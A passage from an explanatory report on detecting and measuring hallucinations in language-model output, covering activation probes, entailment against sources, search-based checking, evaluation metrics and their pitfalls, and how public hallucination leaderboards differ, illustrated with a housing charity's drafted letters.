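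Pawar and colleagues tried token probabilities as a second signal when all the answers agree. In this group, the median hallucinated answer had lower token probabilities than the median sound answer on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had higher token probabilities than the median sound answer, so the second signal helps with only some of them.

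### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. To build one, a developer collects outputs, has them labelled as sound or hallucinated, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. These form a list of numbers, **h**. Training then finds weights **w** and a constant b such that

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

is close to 1 for hallucinated outputs and close to 0 for sound ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) separates two places to read the activations: just before the model starts its answer, which would let software stop it from answering at all, and after the answer is complete.

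Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but it requires labels for training and access to those activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reducing the need for labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. The probe then needs no repeated sampling, but because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, the probe is likely to miss repeated errors too.

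Early probes gave a short answer a single score. For a letter, it is more useful to know which words to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag entities such as names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They had models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts, and Claude, with web search, labelled each entity as supported or not. Every token in an entity got that entity's label. Because only some of those tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", the training rewarded the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a false entity.

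On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a long-text version of semantic entropy. A version of the probe that also slightly adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90, though doing so can change what the model writes. At a 10% false-alarm rate, this version caught about 70% of the hallucinated entities. The labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

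Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop an answer as soon as the probe flagged any token. The remaining answers were more often right, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also stopped about half of the correct answers. They consider the method not yet reliable enough for production.

A more basic problem with entity probes is that many false statements combine real entities wrongly, without inventing any name or date. For example, a letter might give a tenant the 28-day appeal deadline when the 14-day one applies. The probes also did not target conflicts with a supplied document, which are the charity's main concern.

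Other studies of word-level detection differ on how complex the classifier should be. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simple linear probes struggle with the few false entities in a long text, and uses a small neural network instead. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also scores every token and compares the flagged tokens with annotated ones.

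Tan and colleagues tested how well a probe and three other signals detect repeated errors. The table gives the AUROC range across four models and two question sets, with each probe trained and tested on the same set.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| **Token probabilities** | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| **The model's rating of its own answer** | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
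| **Probe** | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| **Probe plus a second model's probe** | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy can score below 0.5 because repeated errors have an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary slightly and so look more likely to be wrong. This result is partly circular, because the study selected the repeated errors by their agreement in meaning. Darshan and colleagues noticed the same circularity in their data. When they replaced their agreement score with measures that did not define the groups, repeated errors were still harder to detect, but by a smaller margin.

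The most promising response so far is in the last row of the table. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, a separate probe scores the second model's activations, and the software takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

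This also loosens the access requirement. When Llama 3.1 70B checked answers from a much smaller Qwen model, a probe on Llama alone reached 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the Qwen model itself. A charity that gets its drafts from a closed model could therefore run them through an open model and probe that one. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on another model's text. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller checker lacks some of the facts. An open model checking a much stronger commercial one may have the same problem.

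### Comparing the output with its source

When the model has worked from a document, the detector can check the output against it. An entailment model compares a sentence from the output with a passage from the source, and classifies the sentence as following from the passage, contradicting it, or neutral. "Penicillin does nothing against viruses" follows from the leaflet in the first section, while "Penicillin cures influenza" contradicts it. The Nobel Prize claim in summary B is neutral because the leaflet neither states it nor rules it out. Whether to flag neutral sentences depends on how the organisation has already defined an error.

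The method needs only the output and its source, so it works with any model. It runs a small model once for each pair of sentence and passage, and makes no extra calls to the model that wrote the draft. It also doesn't rely on differences between drafts, so if the policy says 28 days and the model writes 14 every time, an accurate comparison flags every draft.

The software checks only whether the source supports the summary, so it passes summary A, which repeats the leaflet's wrong year, and summary C, which omits the allergy warning. To catch the omission, it must also check whether the summary entails each fact on a list of essentials. If the software cuts a long document to fit the entailment model, a summary sentence whose support was in the part removed will look unsupported.

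A verdict on a sentence doesn't show which word is wrong. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) scores each word using three kinds of evidence: whether it and its neighbours occur in the source, the entailment verdict on its sentence, and how improbable it is according to a small open model. This doesn't require access to the internals of the model that wrote the text. Hallucinated words tend to come in runs. In RAGTruth, a collection of annotated outputs based on source material, 90% of words that followed a hallucinated word were also hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of words that followed one that wasn't. A classifier that processed the words in sequence reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for one that judged each word separately.

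Word overlap and similar text features alone did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the other two signals added little. The AUROC also makes the detector look better than it is. The detector's F1 score, which is low if either flag precision or sensitivity is low, was only about 0.24 at the standard threshold. Only 5.6% of the words were hallucinated, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false flags.

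With an open model, another option is Lookback Lens, a white-box detector that Itkin uses as a comparison. It measures how much of the model's attention goes to the source and how much to the text it has already written. If the source's share is low, the model may be drifting away from it.

### Checking by search

An open question comes with no document, so the detector has to find its own evidence. It then checks the answer claim by claim, much as FActScore and SAFE do in evaluation. Bestetti and colleagues found 11 such methods, most of which search the web or Wikipedia. Some turn each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, and look up the combination in a structured database such as DBpedia.

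*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes comparison with outside evidence as the most direct check for errors that come from wrong knowledge. For example, if a model repeatedly gives baseball as Masahito Noto's sport, looking up his sport would reveal the error.

Checking claims by search takes time and money. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, and that each claim needs several searches and model calls. A letter with ten claims, at three searches per claim, needs 30 searches and at least 10 verdicts. That may be acceptable before a letter is sent, but it is too slow to run while a user watches the text being generated.

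Search cannot confirm unpublished information, and Alansari and Luqman note that it is very sensitive to the quality of the sources it finds. The judge can also hallucinate. If it has the same misconception as the model that wrote the answer, it may mark the error as correct, so the software should require it to cite the passage behind each verdict.

The charity should search its own policies, since the web may hold another landlord's rules. The check should run a new search for each claim in the draft instead of reusing the passages that the model received. A draft that gives the deadline as 21 days matches the old policy, so the entailment check will pass it. A second search for "appeal deadline" may find the current policy and reveal the conflict. It may also return the old policy again, so the charity should remove outdated documents from the collection or at least mark them.

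### Matching the method to the task

The charity uses a closed model and drafts from documents, so it should start with entailment and add the second search for deadlines, amounts and eligibility conditions. Repeated sampling is worth paying for only if the charity's own test shows that many of the model's errors vary between samples. Li and colleagues found that no family of detectors was best for every task and model, so the table below is a guide to what to test first.

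| Method and extra work per output | Summaries | Answers from documents | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token probabilities:** none | Weak, because long text hides a doubtful word | Cheap extra signal for short answers | Cheap first filter; misses confident errors |
| **Repeated samples or semantic entropy:** about ten more answers, plus comparisons | Expensive; can miss small differences in figures | Finds unstable answers; misses errors that come from a wrong passage | Suits errors that vary; misses those that repeat |
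| **Probe:** almost none, or one reading by a second model | Needs training on conflicts with a source | Needs training on conflicts with a source | Finds some repeated errors; needs labels and an open model |
| **Entailment against the source:** a small-model check per sentence and passage | First choice; omissions need a separate check | First choice; cannot tell that a passage is outdated | Unavailable without a source |
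| **Search:** often tens of searches and model calls | Useful if the source itself may be wrong | Search the whole collection again to catch retrieval failures | First choice where errors are costly and good sources exist |

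## Testing a detector

The housing charity has chosen a detector that scores each draft by comparing it with the charity's policies. Before relying on it, the charity needs to know how many hallucinated drafts the detector will flag, how many it will miss, and how many sound drafts staff will review unnecessarily. Published results rarely give these numbers, and several recent studies suggest that many of the figures they do give are too high.

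### AUROC and the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores above a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three hallucinated drafts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound drafts score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated draft has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

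AUROC does not depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Take two hypothetical detectors whose ROC curves are straight lines with one bend each:

| | AUROC | Sensitivity at 10% false alarms | Sensitivity at 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 0.85 | 80% | 84% |
| **Detector B** | 0.85 | 33% | 100% |

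Detector A catches more than twice as many hallucinations as detector B if the charity can tolerate false alarms on 10% of sound drafts, but detector B catches all of them if it can tolerate 30%. The AUROC does not show this difference.

### The same detector at two prevalences

Suppose the charity uses detector A on 10,000 drafts, with the threshold that gives 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. As with the charity's first 200 drafts, flag precision depends heavily on prevalence:

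| | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated drafts** | 200 | 2,000 |
| **Hallucinated and flagged** | 160 | 1,600 |
| **Hallucinated and missed** | 40 | 400 |
| **False alarms** | 980 | 800 |
| **All flags** | 1,140 | 2,400 |
| **Flag precision** | 14% | 67% |
| **Unflagged drafts that are hallucinated** | 0.5% | 5.3% |

At 2% prevalence, staff have to open about seven flagged drafts to find one hallucination, while at 20%, two in three flagged drafts contain one. But ten times as many hallucinated drafts also go unflagged at 20%, so the higher prevalence is not safer despite the better precision.

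To reach a flag precision of 50% at 2% prevalence without missing more errors, detector A would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% instead of 10%. Many test sets avoid this difficulty because half of their outputs are hallucinated. On such a set, detector A would have a flag precision of 89%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, even to a customer whose 2% prevalence would reduce the precision to 14%.

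### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots flag precision against sensitivity, which this literature calls recall, at every threshold. Unlike AUROC, it shows how false alarms from a large number of sound outputs lower precision. If a detector assigns scores at random, the area under this curve is about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.02 in the first column above and 0.20 in the second. An area of 0.30 is therefore much better than random scoring at 2% prevalence but worse at 50%, so the area means little unless the tester also reports the prevalence.

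*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that a version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.58 and a precision-recall area of 0.20 on question-answering outputs from RAGTruth. The published figures imply that about 18% of the answers were hallucinated, so a precision-recall area of 0.20 is barely better than chance. They also imply that the detector flagged about 80% of all the answers, which makes its sensitivity of 94% less impressive than it sounds.

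Many papers report F1, which combines flag precision and sensitivity at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Detector A's F1 is 0.24 at 2% prevalence and 0.73 at 20%. A useless detector can also have a high F1. If 93% of outputs are hallucinated, software that flags every output has an F1 of 0.96.

### Calibration

Some organisations want to use the score itself, for example by sending any draft with a score above 0.5 to a senior colleague. This works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of drafts with a score near 0.8 are hallucinated, and so on for other scores. To check, a tester sorts outputs into bins by score and calculates the expected calibration error:

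ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share hallucinated in the bin|

A detector with a low ECE (zero is perfect) is not necessarily useful. If 2% of drafts were hallucinated and a detector gave every draft a score of 0.02, its ECE would be zero, but it could not separate the hallucinated drafts from the rest. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on answers from small models and found something close to this. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527. Asking the model to rate its own claims gave the highest AUROC, 0.688, with an ECE of 0.390.

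Calibration also breaks down when prevalence changes. The tester can adjust for this with odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of hallucination in the new setting / odds in the old setting)

In the 20% column, a flag means a 67% chance of hallucination, or odds of 2 to 1. At 2% prevalence, the overall odds of hallucination fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, so the odds after a flag fall to about 0.16, which corresponds to the 14% chance in the table. The adjustment assumes that hallucinations are as easy to detect in the new setting as in the old one.

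### Word-overlap labels

All of these measures depend on the reference labels. Many researchers label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference answer, then combines the shares of the two texts that this sequence makes up. Researchers commonly label any answer that scores below 0.3 as hallucinated.

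Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to appeal, and the reference answer is "28 days". The draft "You have 28 days from the date on your decision letter to ask us for a review" is correct, but only 2 of its 17 words match the reference, so it scores 0.21 and the rule labels it as hallucinated. The wrong answer "21 days" scores 0.5 and passes.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the choice of labels affects detectors' scores. The researchers had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three public sets. They scored six detectors once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

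The largest drop in AUROC was from 0.852 to 0.584, for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one set. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower figure. Measured from the starting figure, the drop is 31%, which still leaves a detector that had looked good performing poorly. On Mistral's answers, all six detectors had a lower average AUROC with the new labels. On Llama's answers, three fell and three rose, so word-overlap labels do not always inflate a detector's score.

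The researchers also had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 on the paper's measure of agreement with these people, and ROUGE-L scored 0.14. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini's labels are also flawed for this purpose, because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal presents nothing as fact.

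Labels from a language model can also inflate the scores of detectors that use one. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested a judge whose prompt included three worked examples. The judge's F1 was 0.93 against labels made by a language model and 0.69 against labels made by people. Its prompt extended the one that produced the language model's labels, so the judge repeated many of the mistakes in those labels and was scored as correct when it did.

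### Output length as a rival detector

ROUGE-L penalises long answers, as the 17-word draft shows. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether accurate or not. A detector that gives long answers higher hallucination scores will therefore agree with labels based on ROUGE-L. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, adding no new facts, the AUROC on one question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

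Length remained a useful signal even with GPT-4o-mini's labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the three question sets, after the researchers had shown the models five example answers:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| **Perplexity** | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| **Eigenscore** (variation in activations between answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
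| **Length of one answer** | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| **Average length of several answers** | 0.721 | 0.713 |

On Mistral's answers, average length beat four of the five more complex methods, and only semantic entropy did better. On Llama's answers, it beat only one. The claim that length rivals complex methods is therefore well supported only for Mistral. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama's answers and 0.89 on Mistral's, so Eigenscore may in large part measure length.

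Other datasets have the same pattern. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers, one hallucinated and one faithful, to the same questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that, on descriptions of chest X-rays, a model that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843, and one that also used confidence and question type had an AUROC of 0.858. Length did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.449, on narrow questions whose answers were all short.

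This relationship is partly real, because a longer answer contains more claims and so has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 46% chance. But if the charity's letters are all about the same length, a detector that relies on length will not help.

A tester can check for this by calculating AUROC separately for outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did so for a detector that reads activations, and its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length bands. It was 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only 31 of them. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead calculated the correlation between score and length after controlling for whether each answer was correct.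 For Llama's answers, this changed the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on one question set, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another.

Not all detectors depend on response length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no consistent link between length and the uncertainty scores it tested, even though one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% among the longest fifth.

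### Artificial errors and other shortcuts

Natural hallucinations are slow to find, so some benchmarks ask a model to write wrong answers on purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* argues that these are too easy to detect. It lists seven requirements for a detector benchmark:

- errors that a model made naturally
- test labels that people have checked
- long source documents
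- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradicted and unsupported claims
- outputs from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks it reviewed meets all seven. The researchers, most of whom work at Amazon, built one that does, called TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 answers, 35% of which are hallucinated.

A small model fine-tuned as a detector scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which contain natural errors. Almost none of this gap comes from HaluEval's larger share of hallucinated answers, which is half. The detector raised so few false alarms on HaluEval that its F1 would still have been about 0.99 at RAGTruth's prevalence. F1 was also lower on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the detector's F1 fell from 0.73 with sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 with sources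 over 5,000, and a simple judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62.

Even these lower figures are probably a little high, because for the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT, the researchers acknowledge choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) offer an explanation for the HaluEval result. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets, including HaluEval, put both the correct and the wrong answer in the prompt. A baseline that only compared the wording of the answers, without running a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's questions. Because wording alone does nearly as well, that result is weak evidence that the probes detect hallucination.

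Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is close to guessing. This probably understates how well detectors can do on RAGTruth. They used 500 RAGTruth answers and held out a fifth for testing, or about 100, of which 31 were hallucinated. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested probes on 2,700 RAGTruth answers from six models and reports an average AUROC of 0.896. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's small sample may explain part of the difference, since 400 answers is little data for training a probe.

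### Results that do not carry over

A detector that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of metrics, from word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, on four datasets. Their tests covered 37 language models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five ways of choosing the next token.

The study compared the metrics with human labels using existing answers from two of the datasets. The answers from the 37 models show only how the metrics change with a model's size and training. GPT-4 agreed best with people on average, with a score of 0.74. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one dialogue dataset but 0.49, worse than guessing, on another.

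Kulkarni and colleagues found that two metrics that seemed to agree well with the better ones on some data had labelled every response as hallucinated. The metrics were usually right because most of the responses were hallucinated. A table of flagged and unflagged outputs would have shown this immediately.

HalluScan shows how combining datasets can mislead. Cherif took 50 questions from each of three public sets (misconceptions, general knowledge and school science) and had four small models answer them, for 600 answers in total. Software labelled each answer by comparing it with the answer key. The six detectors' AUROCs over all 600 answers ranged from 0.454 to 0.688.

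The hallucination rates for the three question sets were 93%, 74% and 2.5%. Software that ignored the answers and scored each one only by which set its question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.91, far above the best detector. An AUROC calculated over all the answers therefore reflects both how well a detector tells question sets apart and how well it tells good answers from bad ones within a set, and the charity needs only the second ability. *Grounding Probes* found a milder version of this effect, with an AUROC of 0.924 when it combined the answers of all six models and 0.896 when it averaged the models' separate results.

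HalluScan's most impressive figure has the same problem. A detector that compares repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.932 on the school science questions, but only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinations, and all 5 came from one model. On that model's answers alone, the AUROC was 0.778. Including answers from three other models, none of which hallucinated, raised it to 0.932.

Cherif also tested whether a threshold chosen on one question set works on another. Thresholds from the two sets with high hallucination rates, general knowledge and misconceptions, gave an average F1 across detectors of only 0.06 on school science. On each other's questions they averaged 0.82 and 0.85, no better than flagging every answer, which would have given 0.85 on general knowledge and 0.96 on misconceptions.

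Three of the six methods tended to give correct answers higher scores than hallucinated ones, and Cherif reversed their scores after seeing the results. A deployed detector could use this correction only if someone had used separate data to find out whether high scores indicate correct or hallucinated answers. HalluScan tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in a single run with 50 questions per set, so it is better evidence of how detector tests go wrong than of which detector to choose.

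### A test the charity could run

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Draw drafts at random from the model in use, with its real prompts and documents. Errors written on purpose are too easy to catch, and another model's errors may be of a different kind. When the charity changes its model, it should repeat the test.

2. Have people label the drafts against the policies without seeing the detector's scores. A judge can help to find drafts worth a second look, but its verdicts should not be the reference labels.

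3. Collect enough hallucinations. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 random drafts contain only about 20. If the detector flags 16 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 100 hallucinations, which would take about 5,000 drafts, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The charity can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring drafts than of the low-scoring ones, as long as it weights the results to undo this.

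4. Choose the threshold on one batch of drafts, write it down, and measure sensitivity and false alarms on another batch. Count any draft that the detector cannot process as unflagged. This can matter a lot: one detector in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their sources were too long.

5. Score the same drafts by length alone. If the detector barely beats word count, the charity is paying for something a spreadsheet can do. It should also compare the two within groups of letters of similar length.

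6. Keep one subject out of all training and tuning, such as eviction letters, and test on it separately. *Grounding Probes* gives some grounds for optimism about a change of model. When its researchers left one model's answers out of training, two of their three test designs showed no clear loss on that model. All the answers still came from RAGTruth, so this says little about a change of subject.

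7. Report sensitivity separately for minor and major errors. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), every detector did better as the wrong answers became more severely wrong. But an answer can be only slightly wrong and still do great harm, like a letter that gives a tenant facing eviction 21 days to appeal instead of 14. Suppose the detector flags 80 of 100 hallucinated drafts, made up of 64 of the 70 with minor errors and 16 of the 30 with major ones. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, but it misses almost half of the errors that could cost someone their home.

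## Comparing published results without a standard metric

Suppose the housing charity wants to replace its model and looks up published hallucination rates before running its own test. It would find the results below for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in 2025. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the last two and cites the others.

| Test | Model and tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
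| **LongFact** | GPT-5 family, no web search | About 1% hallucinated |
| **SimpleQA** | GPT-5-thinking, web search | 95.1% correct, so at most 4.9% wrong |
| **HalluHard** | GPT-5-thinking, no web search | 64.8% hallucinated |
| **HalluHard** | GPT-5, no web search | 71.8% hallucinated |

All four figures may be accurate. LongFact tests long answers about topics the web covers well. SimpleQA uses short questions with one right answer, which a search usually finds. HalluHard uses specialist questions over several turns and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source the model cites does not support it. The figures share no standard metric, so the charity has to find out how each rate was measured before it can use any of them.

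### Four kinds of public test

Public tests fall roughly into four kinds: short factual questions, tasks based on a supplied document, long answers with citations, and tests that developers run on their own models. The table compares one of each.

| | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | FaithJudge leaderboard | HalluHard | LongFact, as OpenAI ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Answer short questions from memory | Summarise or answer from a supplied text | Answer three linked questions, citing sources | Write long answers on well-documented topics |
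| **Tools** | None | None | With and without web search | No web search |
| **Unit** | Answer | Response | Claim (whole response for code) | Claim |
| **Denominator** | Responses that were not correct | All responses | Cited claims that the judge could check | All claims |
| **Judge** | GPT-5.6 Luna, since August 2026 | A model shown human-labelled examples | GPT-5-mini with web search | A language model |
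| **Published rates** | 4% at the lowest (autumn 2026) | 6.3% to 20.7% (2025) | 30.2% to 85.1% (February 2026) | About 1% (August 2025) |

The charity drafts letters from its own policies, so the second column is closest to its work. But the documents, prompts and consequences of a mistake still differ from the charity's.

### Short factual questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs AA-Omniscience to test what models can recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 3,000 questions once, without tools. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. This denominator is the least intuitive of the three described earlier, and people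 misread it.

*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but under that definition the two figures would add up to more than 100%. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, from the same publisher, correctly divides incorrect answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a correct answer to 46% of the questions, and 88% of those failures were wrong answers, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

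The test's net score offers a check, because it is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. For Gemini 3 Pro that comes to about 13.5, close to the published 13. The same relation makes it possible to work out the missing figures for newer models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** (2025, version 1) | 54% | about 40% | about 6% | 88% |
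| **Claude Fable 5.1, max** (2026, version 1.1) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon, high** (2026, version 1.1) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The charity would want a higher threshold for eviction letters.

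Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis board, at 4%. A November 2026 report gave 4.2% for a Gemini model. Artificial Analysis shows only whole numbers, so its 4% is compatible with that figure but does not confirm it. Google has released Gemini 4 Neon since these scores were published.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. It probably declined to answer almost every question. Different models have led on accuracy and hallucination since the test's launch, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

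Artificial Analysis has partly addressed Kalai and colleagues' objection that prominent leaderboards reward guessing. Its Intelligence Index, a single score that combines nine tests, now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Wrong guesses now lower the score, though a model that guesses more can still offset that loss by answering more questions correctly.

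SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers drew from SimpleQA, handles abstention differently. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Applied to the original SimpleQA results compared earlier, this formula would give about 30 for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined half the questions, and about 24 for its o4-mini, which declined almost none. Plain accuracy ranks o4-mini higher. The score does not report errors directly, so readers need the underlying counts to compare it with a hallucination rate.

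Web search changes a model's results on short-question tests more than the choice of formula does. Fan and colleagues consider SimpleQA largely saturated for models with web access, because about 3% of its reference answers are probably wrong and GPT-5-thinking is within 5 points of a perfect score. A rate measured without tools describes the model's memory, so it is a poor guide to a product that searches before it answers.

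### Summaries and answers from documents

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Each model summarises the same documents, and Vectara uses HHEM, a detection model it trained, to check whether the documents support each summary. An August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists an answer rate beside each hallucination rate, so readers can see whether a model did well partly by refusing to summarise some documents.

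Vectara has changed both the documents and the judge behind its leaderboard. It replaced the documents because models had clustered at the top and the old set could no longer separate them. The judge went from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1 and then HHEM-2.3. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the new set has more than 7,700 articles, from 50 to 24,000 words long. A model could therefore have a higher hallucination rate in 2026 than its predecessor had in 2024 because it summarised longer articles. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures, because Vectara does not release the documents and the open version of its judge may behave differently from the one used for the leaderboard.

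Vectara also runs a second leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the company built it around FaithJudge, the judge that sees human-labelled examples, because of limitations in existing detectors. It covers summaries, question answering and writing text from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for 12 models, including 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B.

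Reporting FaithJudge's hallucination rates to two decimal places suggests more precision than the judge can provide. Its best balanced accuracy on FaithBench is 84%, which means that its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.68. If they were 0.73 and 0.95, a model that never hallucinated would score 5%. Correcting for judge errors would then lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 6.26% to 1.9% and GPT-4.1's from 11.94% to 10.2%. The order would stay the same, but GPT-4.1's rate would go from about double to more than five times Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A different split between sensitivity and specificity would give different corrected rates, so a leaderboard should publish both.

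FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, also has models answer from a long document, but it counts unhelpful answers as failures. Its judges, three models from different developers, first reject responses that do not properly address the request, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. They then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. The published score is the share of responses that pass both checks, so one minus that score is not a hallucination rate, because it includes unhelpful answers as well as hallucinations.

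### Long answers with citations

HalluHard covers legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected its 950 opening questions. After the model under test answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

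In the first three fields, the judge extracts claims that come with a citation and checks five from each response. It searches for each cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs, to check that the source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so checking only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

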